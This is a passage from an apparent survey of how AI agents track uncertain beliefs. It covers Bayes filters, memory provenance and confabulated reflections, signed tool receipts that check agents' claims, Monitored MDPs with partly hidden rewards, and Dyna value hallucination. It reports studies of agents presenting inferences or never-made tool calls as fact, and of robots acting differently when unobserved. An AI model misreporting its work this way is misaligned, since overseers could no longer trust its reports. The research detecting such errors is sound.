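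That knowledge made a difference in one task. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to heat an egg and put it in the bin, but the egg was already there. When the agent had only a program that warned it about invalid actions, it searched the fridge, shelves, cabinets and drawers until it ran out of steps, including many places where the game never puts eggs. With the filter, it tried the more likely places on the list, asked again, and then looked in the bin.

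To test whether the probabilities themselves helped, Kumar and colleagues changed the game so that objects were much more likely to be in some places than in others. With ten possible places, for example, an object would be in the most likely place 42% of the time and in the least likely place 2%. Agents that saw the probabilities found objects faster than agents that saw the same places in random order without probabilities, but by the end of the allowed steps, both groups had completed about the same number of tasks.

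Claude Sonnet 4.6 could already do most of the ALFWorld tasks unaided, so the filter only made it slightly faster there. In BabyAI, a grid world that the model had not mastered, the filter brought substantial gains. The filter therefore seems to help more when a task is hard for the model, even if the model is strong.

### Where the model of the environment comes from

In both filter experiments, the researchers wrote the environment's rules into the filter by hand. That is possible for a game with known rules, but most software tasks have no list of possible states, let alone correct probabilities for moving between them.

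One obstacle to computing the exact belief is the number of possible states, which doubles with each fact that can be true or false. Thirty such facts produce over a billion states. A *particle filter* avoids listing them all by tracking a sample. It moves each sampled state according to the transition model, then favours those that make the actual observation more likely. Other filters reduce the computation by treating some facts as independent. These methods approximate the exact belief, and they still need a transition model and an observation model.

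The choice of transition model can change the belief a lot, as the directory example shows. After a listing without `archive`, the belief that the directory exists is 0.15. Suppose the agent runs `mkdir` again. If every attempt has an independent 90% chance of working, the prediction step raises the belief to 0.92. But if the command fails only when the agent lacks permission to write in that folder, the second attempt will fail if the first did, so the belief should stay at 0.15. Under both models, the first attempt had a 90% chance of success, so the agent's observations so far don't favor either one.

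An exact calculation with a wrong observation model also produces confident errors. If the reports in the Tiger problem were only 60% accurate but the filter assumed 85%, two matching reports would produce a belief of 97% when the correct figure was 69%. Opening the door would then lose 24 points on average instead of gaining 7. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (Majumdar, 2026), a theoretical study of agents that choose among very many tools, derives a loss proportional to the error in the belief. The result assumes that small errors in choosing tools have only small effects. That assumption fails in the directory example, where one wrong belief can destroy two files.

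A software agent's observations are also text rather than a few fixed signals, so some component has to interpret them. For example, it has to recognize that `sudo: not found` means a missing program, not a lack of permission. If a language model does the interpreting, it can misread a message and pass the misreading to the filter as an observation.

When the structure is known but the probabilities are not, the filter can treat the unknown probabilities as part of the hidden state and learn them as it runs. Chattopadhayay and Halder mention this extension but do not test it. The extension makes the belief much larger, and the exact calculation is usually impractical.

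Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, had a language model write the environment model as code. Their system learns as follows:

1. People supply ten demonstrations of the task, with a record of the hidden states, and define what counts as a state, an action and an observation.
2. The language model writes four short programs that describe the starting states, the effects of actions, the observations and the rewards.
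3. The system checks what share of the recorded outcomes each program treats as possible, and returns the failures to the language model for repair.
4. A particle filter and a planning algorithm use the finished programs to choose actions. After each episode, the system adds the new experience to its data and repairs the programs again.

The system matched or outperformed the other learning methods on two classic problems, including the Tiger problem, and on five small grid worlds. Asking the language model directly for each action sometimes worked, but the model often got stuck in loops. In a test with a real robot searching for an apple, the system learned from the demonstrations that the apple was always on a certain kind of furniture. It then searched more efficiently than a filter that started by giving every location equal probability.

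The results depended on the data. A version that learned only from demonstrations walked into lava, because no demonstrator had done so and the programs didn't describe what would happen. Similarly, in the directory example, if `mkdir` succeeded in every demonstration, the language model might write a program in which it never fails. The filter would then assign a probability of one to the directory existing, and no listing could lower it, because multiplying a zero probability of failure by any likelihood still gives zero.

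The check in step 3 has the opposite weakness. It tests whether a program allows each recorded outcome, not whether it assigns the right probability. A program in which a listing shows `archive` half the time, whether or not the directory exists, would pass completely, but a filter using it would learn nothing from the listing. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that the check favours overly broad distributions and can make the agent less efficient. The check's score is therefore no evidence that the resulting beliefs are calibrated.

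The system also has to learn the true states after each episode. On the robot, this was easy because the only unknown was the apple's position, which the robot learned by finding the apple. For a software agent in a test environment, a harness could inspect the disk after every command. It usually couldn't inspect the state of a remote service that the agent reaches only through tool calls.

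## Memory that records where a belief came from and how certain it is

When an agent can't inspect the true state of a service after a task, it has only its own account of what happened. Many agents save these accounts in a *memory*, a store outside the model, and read the relevant entries in later attempts.

An inference saved to memory can later look like a fact. Suppose the agent in the directory example saves the note "Created `archive` and moved the three files there." In a new session the next day, it retrieves the note but not the blank outputs it was inferred from. The note appears in the prompt beside others that came from real file listings, and nothing distinguishes them. If the agent acts on the note and again gets a blank output, it may save a second note that appears to confirm the first.

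*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents can trace their evidence, recommends that each memory entry include its source type, time, author, supporting evidence, confidence and history of changes, along with the operation that produced it (such as summarising). It also recommends keeping raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revised entries separate. Without this information, a later check can cover only the entry's wording.

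### Reflections about the wrong task

The agent in *Reflexion* learns only through written memory. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short critique of what went wrong, and the harness adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. In ALFWorld, the agent is told only that the attempt failed, so it has to infer why.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied what happens when that inference is wrong. They use the term *memory confabulation* for a false account of the task that enters memory and guides later attempts despite evidence against it. To detect it in logs, they count a reflection as confabulated if it doesn't name the object the task is about. They also measure how often an agent repeats itself:

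repetition rate = (reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections − 1)

Two reflections count as near copies if they score at least 0.85 out of 1 on a standard measure of text similarity. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four are near copies of earlier ones, the rate of near copies is 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call an environment "frozen" when this rate is 0.5 or more.

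They applied this to existing logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld environments. The model needed at least one reflection in 50 of them, and 16 of those were frozen. None of the 121 reflections in the frozen environments named the correct object, even though the game reset and restated the task before every attempt. In one environment, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The researchers took the correct object from the name of each game file, so the result depends on whether they matched every log to the right file.

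Agents needed 7.6 attempts on average in frozen environments and 1.5 in the others, but harder tasks could explain both the repetition and the delay. Dixit and colleagues therefore ran the 16 environments again and wiped the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them at the first attempt, where it had needed seven and eight attempts with memory. It failed the other 14 in all ten attempts, so the researchers classified those as too hard for the model. But according to the attempt counts in their table, the original agent solved ten of those 14 within ten attempts, even with wrong reflections in its memory. The same table also lists none of the 16 as solved. The evidence that false memories caused failures therefore comes from two environments.

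Dixit and colleagues then had a program do part of the diagnosis. It searched the log for repeated actions and actions that had produced the reply "Nothing happens", and added them to the prompt for the next reflection. The share of reflections that named the correct object rose from zero to 86%, and the repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The prompt also restated the task and asked for exact object names, so the list of failed actions may not account for all of the improvement. Correct memories did not give the agent the skill that the tasks required. It still solved only three of the 16 environments, and GPT-4o mini, which named the correct object in all 142 of its reflections without this help, solved two.

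A memory can also store each lesson with the evidence for it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes WikiTrace, a system that links every lesson to the complete, unchanged record of the run it came from. In one of the paper's examples, one rule in memory was that an ALFWorld lamp task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. The record of the original run contradicted this rule, and an agent that followed it failed a task it could solve without memory. An agent can find such an error by following the link, but only if it chooses to check the record.

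### Keeping several conclusions with their probabilities

A lesson can be wrong because the evidence supported more than one conclusion. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose requests to a service, API X, repeatedly time out. The timeouts might have come from a temporary limit on the number of requests, but a typical memory stores only "API X failed". The agent then avoids the service and never makes the request that would show it working again.

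Their system, BeliefMem, stores competing conclusions as separate entries. It works as follows:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a new observation and lists the conclusions it supports. Each conclusion concerns an *attribute*, such as the status of API X, and receives a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of the evidence.
2. **Add.** If the attribute is new, the system stores the conclusion with that number as its probability, after raising or lowering it if necessary to fit between 0.7 and 0.9.
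3. **Merge.** If the observation supports a conclusion already in memory, the system raises that conclusion's probability.
4. **Demote.** If the observation supports a different conclusion about the same attribute, the system cuts the old conclusion's probability to 0.25 and keeps the earlier value as a dated version.
5. **Retrieve.** The system ranks attributes by their similarity to the current situation and by how recently it updated them. The agent receives up to four conclusions for each selected attribute, with their probabilities.

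The merging step uses a rule called *noisy-OR*. If p is the stored probability and Δ is the strength of the new evidence, then:

new p = min(1 − (1 − p) × (1 − Δ), 0.99)

A conclusion stored with confidence 0.7 rises to 0.88 after supporting evidence of strength 0.6, and to about 0.95 after another observation of the same strength. The system caps confidence at 0.99 so that it never treats anything as certain.

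This requires much less computation than a Bayes filter but loses some of its protection. The Bayes filter compares how likely an observation is under each possible state, while noisy-OR scores one conclusion at a time. Noisy-OR treats every supporting observation as independent, so an agent's own summary of a timeout would raise the probability again if the system mistook it for a new observation. The demotion rule can instead lower confidence too sharply. A conclusion that has reached 0.99 after many observations drops to 0.25 as soon as one observation supports a rival, however weak the new evidence. Liao and colleagues state that the stored numbers are confidence scores for ranking and updating, not calibrated probabilities.

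They tested the system in ALFWorld with an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. The averages over familiar and unfamiliar room layouts were:

| Memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| ReadAgent, the best of the other memory methods | 54.0% |
| BeliefMem, using all the stored experience | 58.7% |
| BeliefMem, using half the stored experience | 59.9% |
| The same, but with all conclusions shown without probabilities | 51.8% |
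| The same, but with only the likeliest conclusion kept | 28.7% |

The last two rows suggest that keeping the alternatives mattered more than showing their probabilities. But the version with one conclusion per attribute did far worse than ReadAgent, which doesn't store probabilities either, so that version may be an unusually weak form of ordinary memory.

The gains were smaller on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. With GPT-4o mini, BeliefMem scored 42.4 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, against 41.0 for the best published result of an earlier method, Mem0. With GPT-4o, the scores were 42.9 and 39.7.

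Liao and colleagues also planted 102 wrong conclusions in memory and followed each with ten updates that mixed correct and misleading observations. The correct conclusion overtook the wrong one nearly twice as often in BeliefMem as in a memory that kept a single conclusion. In a separate test on 211 LoCoMo questions, the true conclusion had the highest score at the end in 87.7% of cases. This suggests that the scores help separate true conclusions from false ones, but it doesn't show how often a conclusion stored at 0.9 is true. In the main ALFWorld test, the memories came from expert demonstrations collected beforehand, so the test doesn't show whether BeliefMem stops an agent from entrenching its own mistakes.

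### Source fields that the model cannot write

BeliefMem relies on a language model to decide what an observation supports and how strongly. The harness can record the source of an entry without the model's judgement, because it runs the tools itself. This is useful because models are often poor at judging whether they wrote a word themselves. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant whose software adds a line to a permanent log for every tool call, recording the tool, its inputs, the time, and the files it read and wrote. If the only evidence for a link between a file and its source is the model's own statement, the software labels the link "declared" and never upgrades it.

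Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, adds a signature to such records and checks the agent's answers against them:

1. The model requests a tool call, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness writes a *receipt* with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, the main facts in the output, and hashes of the input and output. A *hash* is a short code that changes if the data change.
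3. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that did not happen.
4. The model receives the output and the receipt's identifier. It writes its answer and tags each claim as, for example, direct tool output, an inference or unsupported.
5. A program compares the claims with the receipts. It rejects a claim that cites a nonexistent receipt, or one that reports five emails when the receipt records three. For an inference, it checks that the premises are on a receipt.

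In the published format, the signature covers the hashes but not the separate fields for the count and the main facts, so the harness has to protect those fields another way.

Basu tested the method on 1,800 simulated answers in four languages. Of these, 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 errors of each type:

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
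| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the output | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The program raised false alarms on 4% of the 600 correct answers. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the average across the six equally common error types is 87%. All the errors were artificial, and agents' natural mistakes may be subtler. Detecting inferences presented as fact depends partly on the model's own tags. Claude models supplied these tags in about 92% of answers and open models in about 85%. The program treated answers without tags as unsupported.

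*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) applies the same idea to what enters an agent's memory. It places a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program signs a receipt for each tool call and distinguishes calls that succeeded from those that failed, crashed or never ran. The memory accepts only signed entries, and the software provides no way to sign the model's own narration. An inference can enter only if it is labelled as one. In Maxwell's tests, the memory blocked all 100 unauthorised entries, half of them narration and half with forged signatures, which shows that the check works as programmed.

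Finding unsupported claims in ordinary prose was harder. In 60 live runs with two open models, Maxwell's checker caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but flagged 13 of the 34 acceptable answers. Seven of those false alarms were honest reports that the agent had tried something and failed.

A model can fail to use a correct source label. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) gave a model original records together with summaries that contradicted them, and instructed it to trust the originals. With source labels, it answered 45 of 64 questions correctly when there was no false summary, 34 when there was one, and 32 when there were five copies of it, which is the score expected from guessing. When the harness removed the summaries, the score stayed at 45 because the prompt was the same regardless of how many there had been. The 64 questions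 came from 32 invented cases, and the model had only half a billion parameters. A stronger model might use the labels better.

Alpay and Alpay also make each entry list the entries it came from. A program can follow these links back to the original records and count five summaries of one file listing as a single source. This prevents the double counting that distorts a Bayes filter, if no links are missing.

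Some providers already sign some of what their models write, but these signatures don't cover what tools return. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning, and Google signs Gemini 3's reasoning and tool calls. When a developer sends this material back, the provider can verify that it came from the model.

### What a receipt proves

Suppose the harness in the directory example issues a receipt for `mkdir archive` that includes the arguments, the working folder and the exit status.

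| Claim | Does the receipt establish it? |
|---|---|
| The command ran in this folder | Yes |
| The command reported success | Yes |
| `archive` exists now | No, because another program may have removed it since |
| The user wanted the directory here | No |

Alpay and Alpay prove that a program can't always tell whether a signed statement is true from the statement and signature alone. Someone could sign the same statement in a world where it is true and in one where it is false, and the program would receive the same input in both. Maxwell gives a practical example in which a faulty tool reports success, resulting in a validly signed receipt for something false.

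A true output can also mislead, as in Gurram's wrong-argument test, where the tool's answer was genuine but about the wrong city.

### Revising a belief when the tool is wrong

Even an agent with a perfect record of its sources has to decide how much each tool output should change its beliefs. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The researchers took runs in which an agent had answered correctly, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with accurate tools. They tested six kinds of change on three models, in 3,175 runs overall.

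The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged, but 54.8% did so without saying that any earlier evidence had been wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually failed to notice when fluently written evidence was wrong.

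These agents recovered far more often than Gurram's did. One likely reason is that HotpotQA asks about facts from Wikipedia, which a model may remember from training, whereas Gurram's agents needed values that only the tool could supply. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the agent revised a belief, since the agent may have ignored the altered output. If an agent recovers without flagging the false output, that output stays in the transcript with a genuine source label, and a later summary could store it as an observation.

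A false tool output can also lead an agent to abandon a correct belief. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to answer questions about images. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer before calling the tool, and the tool then returned a false output. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%). Another model judged which outputs were false, so the figure is approximate.

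An agent should defer less to a tool when it was already confident in its own answer. Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and it answers "no". By Bayes' rule, an agent that was 95% sure of "yes" should still be 83% sure, while an agent that was 60% sure should drop to 27% and change its answer. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models don't make this distinction reliably. Tool evidence helped when the models' beliefs were weak, but it also overwrote strong, correct beliefs. Most of the harm occurred when the model's own answer had better support than the tool could be expected to provide.

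Agents also make the reverse mistake. *Seeing Isn't Believing* reports that agents in simulated physical environments often keep a belief after an explicit observation contradicts it, which the paper calls *belief inertia*. A general instruction to trust tools more, or less, would therefore correct one mistake but worsen the other.

The harness can help by flagging a suspicious output when it arrives. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested software that detects silent tool failures and adds a notice to the tool's result. Across four models, agents completed 90 of 320 tasks (28.1%) with the notices and 35 (10.9%) without them. Both groups were told to inspect unexpected outputs, so that instruction alone was much less effective than the instruction combined with timely notices. The notices could also list substitute tools, and the agents switched to one in almost half the cases. Some of the improvement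 may have come from knowing what to do next rather than from doubting the output.

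## Rewards the agent cannot always see

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that an agent sees a reward after every action, but in practice the reward often depends on a person or sensor that isn't always there. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, it gets no negative feedback, but the spill is just as bad. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe this situation mathematically in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2024). In their framework, every action has a reward, but the agent sees only some of the rewards.

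### The monitor

The framework adds a second process, the *monitor*, which determines what the agent sees. The environment and the monitor each have their own state, actions and rewards. For the robot, the environment state includes where the dishes are, and the monitor state includes whether the owner is home. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent sees both states and chooses an action for each process, such as washing a dish and asking for feedback.
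2. The environment generates a reward, rᴱ, which the agent does not see directly.
3. The monitor gives the agent either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "not observed".
4. The agent also receives a monitor reward, rᴹ, which it always sees. This is often a cost, such as −0.2 for asking.

The agent's goal is to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ × (rᴱₜ + rᴹₜ)

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The sum includes every environment reward, even when the agent received ⊥, so the robot can't improve its score by hiding a spill. The monitor's state also has no effect on rᴱ. A robot that has learned that spills are bad when the owner is home can therefore conclude that they are equally bad when the owner is out.

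Here the agent knows what state it is in, unlike in a partially observable Markov decision process, but it may not know how good its action was. In the directory example, an agent that has listed the folder knows that `archive` exists, but it may never learn whether the user wanted the directory there. Software agents are often uncertain about both the state and the quality of their actions.

### A missing reward is not a zero

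Suppose an action always costs 10, and the monitor shows the cost one time in five. After 50 attempts, the agent has seen −10 ten times and ⊥ forty times. It could estimate the average reward in two ways:

Recording ⊥ as zero: (10 × −10 + 40 × 0) / 50 = −2

Averaging only what it saw: (10 × −10) / 10 = −10

The second estimate is correct. An agent that used the first would prefer this action to one that always visibly costs 5.

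An agent makes the same mistake if its harness drops error messages and it reads a blank output after `mkdir` as "no errors".

Averaging only the visible rewards also misleads when visibility depends on the outcome. Suppose an action gives a reward of 2 half the time and −10 the other half, so its true average is −4. The monitor shows every gain but only one loss in five, perhaps because the losses come from accidents that tend to damage the sensor. In 100 attempts, the agent sees on average 50 gains and 10 losses, which add up to zero, so both methods give an average of zero. More attempts will not correct this error. To correct it, the agent would need to know how visibility depends on the outcome, or find a monitor state in which it sees every reward.

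When visibility does not depend on the outcome, the agent can keep a *reward model*, which estimates the reward for each environment state and action using only the rewards the agent has seen. Whenever the agent receives ⊥, it uses this estimate as inferred feedback in place of the missing observed feedback.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) compares this approach with two simpler ones. The paper's simulated robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and -1 for watering a wet one. At any step it can ask to see its reward, which subtracts 0.2 from its total. The best policy is to ask for feedback while learning and then stop asking.

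- With a reward model, the robot soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible score.
- When it recorded ⊥ as zero, it never stopped asking. Watering a dry plant seemed to be worth 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it.
- When it discarded every step with a hidden reward, it kept paying for feedback whenever it watered a plant, because it never learned from watering without feedback.

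### Why optimistic exploration fails

A reward model is useful only if the agent sees enough rewards to build it. Many exploration methods rely on *optimism*, assuming that an uncertain action is good until experience shows otherwise. The agent tries the action, and if it sees a low reward, it lowers its estimate and tries something else.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails in a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right. The agent starts near the left end. It sees a coin's reward only if it has first pushed a button, which reduces its total reward. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, because the coin's reward counts whether or not the agent sees it.

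An optimistic agent first assumes that both coins are equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one. It receives ⊥, which gives it no reason to lower its estimate, so it takes the same coin in the next episode. It never pushes the button, because doing so appears only to reduce its total reward. A reward model doesn't help, because the agent never sees a coin's reward to learn from.

More feedback elsewhere doesn't necessarily help either. If every empty cell had a visible penalty that grew with the distance from the large coin, the optimistic agent would still take the small coin, because doing so ends the penalties sooner.

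An agent that already knew the value of both coins would have no reason to push the button. *Posterior sampling* also fails for this reason. The agent picks one plausible version of the environment at random and acts as if it were true, and pushing the button is a waste in every version, so it never pushes the button. The button is valuable only to an agent that is unsure which version is true, as listening is in the Tiger problem. An agent that plans with its full belief state can account for that value, but the calculation is often impractical even in small environments.

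### Exploring without using rewards

The 2024 method avoids the problem by keeping rewards out of the decision about where to explore. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often, counting the monitor's states and actions as well as the environment's. This becomes its goal. A fixed order breaks ties, so the agent keeps the same goal until it gets there.
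2. It divides the logarithm of the number of steps so far by the number of times it has tried the goal. If the result is above a fixed threshold, the agent explores. Otherwise it takes the action that it currently believes is best.
3. To explore, it mostly takes the action that should bring it to the goal soonest, with some random actions mixed in. It learns the routes from a separate signal, which is 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.
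4. It updates its estimates of the routes and of the value of each action. If the reward is hidden, it uses the reward model's estimate.

With a threshold of 1, for example, the agent at step 1,000 explores until it has tried every combination 7 times. At step 1,000,000, it needs only 14 tries of each. The share of time spent exploring therefore shrinks towards zero, although exploration never stops completely.

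The method works because the agent always knows whether it has reached its goal. In the corridor, pushing the button is one of the combinations the agent has to try, so it will push the button no matter how bad that looks.

Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent eventually learns the best policy if three conditions hold. The agent must be able to reach every combination from every other, every environment reward must be visible under some circumstances, and the monitor must be truthful, meaning it shows either the true reward or ⊥. The proof doesn't cover how long learning takes.

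They tested the method in small environments, mostly grids with coins and hazards, first with every reward visible and then with five monitors:

- one that hides half of all non-zero rewards at random
- one that shows a reward if the agent pays to ask
- one that the agent switches on and off with a button
- one with several experts, of whom only one is available at a time
- one that shows rewards only after a correct sequence of costly actions

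The five comparison methods included optimism and several ways of adding random actions or bonuses for rarely tried ones. Like the new method, all five had a reward model. Across 100 runs per setting, only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every environment with every monitor. Optimism worked very well when all rewards were visible and the environment had no randomness, but hiding half the non-zero rewards made it settle on a worse policy.

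### Rewards that nobody can ever see

Sometimes no action will make a reward visible. A sensor may not cover part of the house, or the owner may never be home in the evening. The 2024 method's guarantee doesn't apply to these cases, and the agent would keep returning to such places without ever seeing the reward.

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) assume that a reward the agent has never seen is the worst possible. In their illustration, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The agent chooses the gold, so it may miss the treasure. This policy is *minimax-optimal*, meaning it is the best policy in the worst of the environments that the agent can't tell apart.

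An agent that made this assumption from the start would avoid every unfamiliar action and never discover which rewards it could see. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode:

1. Before each episode, the agent updates its estimates of the environment's rewards, the monitor's rewards and the effects of its actions.
2. It decides whether to *observe* or *optimize*. The number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total, so they become rarer.
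3. In an observe episode, it ignores what the rewards are worth and plans to see ones it has never seen, with a small bonus for rarely tried combinations.
4. In an optimize episode, it plans to earn as much as possible. It adds an optimistic bonus to each estimate, which shrinks as it gathers more data. For an environment reward it has never seen, it uses the lowest possible value without a bonus.

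In an observe episode, the agent needs to know when to give up on a reward. If it has tried a combination n times and received ⊥ every time, the algorithm's upper estimate of the chance of seeing the reward on the next try is

1 − e^(−β/n)

where β sets how cautious the agent is about giving up. With β = 3, the estimate is 95% after one failed attempt, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The agent gradually shifts its attention to rewards it has a better chance of seeing.

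Kazemipour and colleagues prove a limit on the number of steps at which the agent's policy is noticeably worse than the minimax-optimal one. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward, so it becomes about twenty times larger if the monitor shows a reward one time in twenty instead of every time. They also show in a simpler problem that this dependence is essentially unavoidable.

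The researchers compared the new algorithm with the 2024 method on 48 benchmarks from the earlier work. It did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five. They also built a grid with a treasure worth 1, a snake with a penalty of 10, and several cells where the agent never sees the penalty of 10. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells, even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time, while the 2024 method kept entering them. When the researchers told the new algorithm in advance how the monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps.

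The comparison on this grid favours the new algorithm in two ways. First, the hidden rewards were the worst possible, as the algorithm assumes, so the test doesn't measure how much this assumption hurts performance when hidden rewards are harmless. Second, the 2024 method started with random guesses about rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it too would eventually learn the right policy if it started with pessimistic guesses. They also tuned their own algorithm's settings by hand for each environment.

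### When a learned model fills in the rewards

Both algorithms count how often the agent has tried each combination, which is impossible in larger environments. Even the plant-watering robot's ten-by-ten room has more than 10²¹ possible states. Mohammedalamen and Bowling therefore used a neural network as the reward model. It predicts rewards from the robot's view of the room, so it can estimate them even for situations the robot has never encountered.

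In one test, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. An agent that treats every state separately can't know whether to water plants on the right, but the robot watered plants correctly on both sides. The model's average squared error on hidden rewards was 1.004 times its error on visible ones, so it was almost equally accurate for both. The plants looked the same and needed the same care in both halves, so what the network had learned on the left also applied on the right.

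They then added four cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus gave a reward of −1, but the robot never saw this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, although they looked different. The error ratio rose to more than two billion, partly because the error on visible rewards was almost zero. Predicting +1 where the true reward is −1 gives a squared error of only 4. A developer who checked the model only against rewards the robot had seen would have found it nearly perfect.

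### Using the model's uncertainty

A single network gives one prediction, whether its training data included thousands of similar cases or none. To estimate uncertainty, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 networks on the same visible rewards, each from a different random start. The networks' predictions should agree where the data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. The researchers then repeatedly sampled ten networks and improved the robot's policy according to the predictions that gave it the lowest scores. Using only the lowest of the ten predictions makes the robot more cautious than averaging the lowest five.

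This time both halves of the room contained ordinary plants and cacti, so the robot could see the penalty for watering a cactus. The unmonitored half also contained five kinds of unfamiliar plant. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in an earlier version of the paper, also give results for a policy that used the average of all ten networks. The table shows how often per episode the robot watered plants in the unmonitored half:

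| Plant | One network | Average of ten | Worst five of ten | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| The unfamiliar kind it watered most | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| The unfamiliar kind it watered second most | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The robot rarely or never watered the other three unfamiliar kinds under any policy. The kind it watered most had the exact opposite code to a cactus. The researchers suggest that a single network may have treated it as a "super-plant".

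Most of the reduction for that plant came with averaging, before the researchers added any caution. The size of the improvement is also unclear because the single-network figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.81 to 8.02. The cautious policies watered ordinary plants more often than the single network did, so they did not simply make the robot less active.

The researchers did not report a test of the cautious policies in the room where the robot had wrongly watered the cacti. There, the networks would have learned only from ordinary plants and might all have made the same wrong prediction, in which case comparing them would not have revealed the error.

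### How far the results extend

All of these experiments were in small simulated environments, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave real-world tests to future work. Their neural networks also became less reliable with long training. In the test where the robot could get feedback by accepting a penalty, its performance fell after about six million steps and it started asking for feedback again.

None of these papers applies the framework to language-model agents. Such an agent's feedback may be wrong as well as missing. The original framework allows a monitor to report false rewards, but the later methods assume that any reward it reports is correct. A tool that reports success after a failure breaks that assumption, because the agent receives a false reward where it should have received ⊥.

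## Outcomes the agent simulates for itself

An agent can fill in a hidden reward with a learned estimate, but some agents also deliberately generate whole outcomes. They learn a model of the environment, use it to predict what an action would do, and then plan or train on the prediction. Simulated experience is attractive because real experience can be slow, expensive or, as with an overwritten file, impossible to undo. But the agent generates every simulated outcome itself, and if it trains on those outcomes, it also learns the model's mistakes.

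### Real and simulated steps in one loop

The classic design is *Dyna*, which dates from 1990. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, describe how it works. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This is its estimate of the total reward it will collect after taking that action. The loop goes as follows:

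1. The agent takes action a in the real environment and sees the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target, which is r + γ × (the highest Q available in s′). As before, γ gives later rewards less weight.
3. It updates its environment model with the same experience.
4. It picks a state and an action from its past, gets a reward and a next state from the model, and applies step 2 to them. It does this several times before it acts again.

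Steps 2 and 4 update Q(s, a) by the same rule, so the agent can't tell afterwards how much of the value came from the environment and how much from the model.

This did little harm in the small, predictable environments of the early work, because the agent could store every outcome in a table and its model could be perfect. But learned models of larger environments make errors.

### Values for states that cannot occur

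The target in step 2 relies on the agent's estimate for the state it lands in. When that state is real, the agent continues from there and can correct the estimate. But the agent may rarely or never reach a simulated state. For example, a faulty model of file moves might predict that `jan.txt` ends up in both the old folder and the new one. The agent never experiences such a state, so the estimate for it stays at its initial value.

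Suppose an action is really worth 0, but the model predicts that it leads to an impossible state with an untrained value of 10. If the predicted reward is 0 and γ is 0.9, the simulated target is 9. Suppose each update moves the estimate halfway to its target, and the agent makes five simulated updates after each real one. The estimate eventually cycles between about 4.4 after each real update and about 8.9 after the simulated ones. The agent keeps observing the true result but still acts as if the action were valuable.

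Aminmansour and colleagues call this the *Hallucinated Value Hypothesis*. To address the problem, they run the model backwards from a state the agent has visited. The model generates an earlier state and action that could have led there, and the agent updates the simulated state's value towards the real state's value. If the simulated state can't occur, the error mostly affects a state the agent will never be in. When the model goes back several steps, the agent adds up the simulated rewards along the way, but the update target still ends with the value of a real state.

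They compared this with three other versions of Dyna in BorderWorld, an environment built to provoke the problem. When the model was imperfect, all but the new version failed. The same pattern appeared in three standard test problems.

### Short simulations and disagreeing models

Errors also build up when a model predicts from its own predictions. If each step is right 95% of the time and one wrong step spoils the rest, 77% of five-step simulations are right throughout, but only 36% of 20-step ones.

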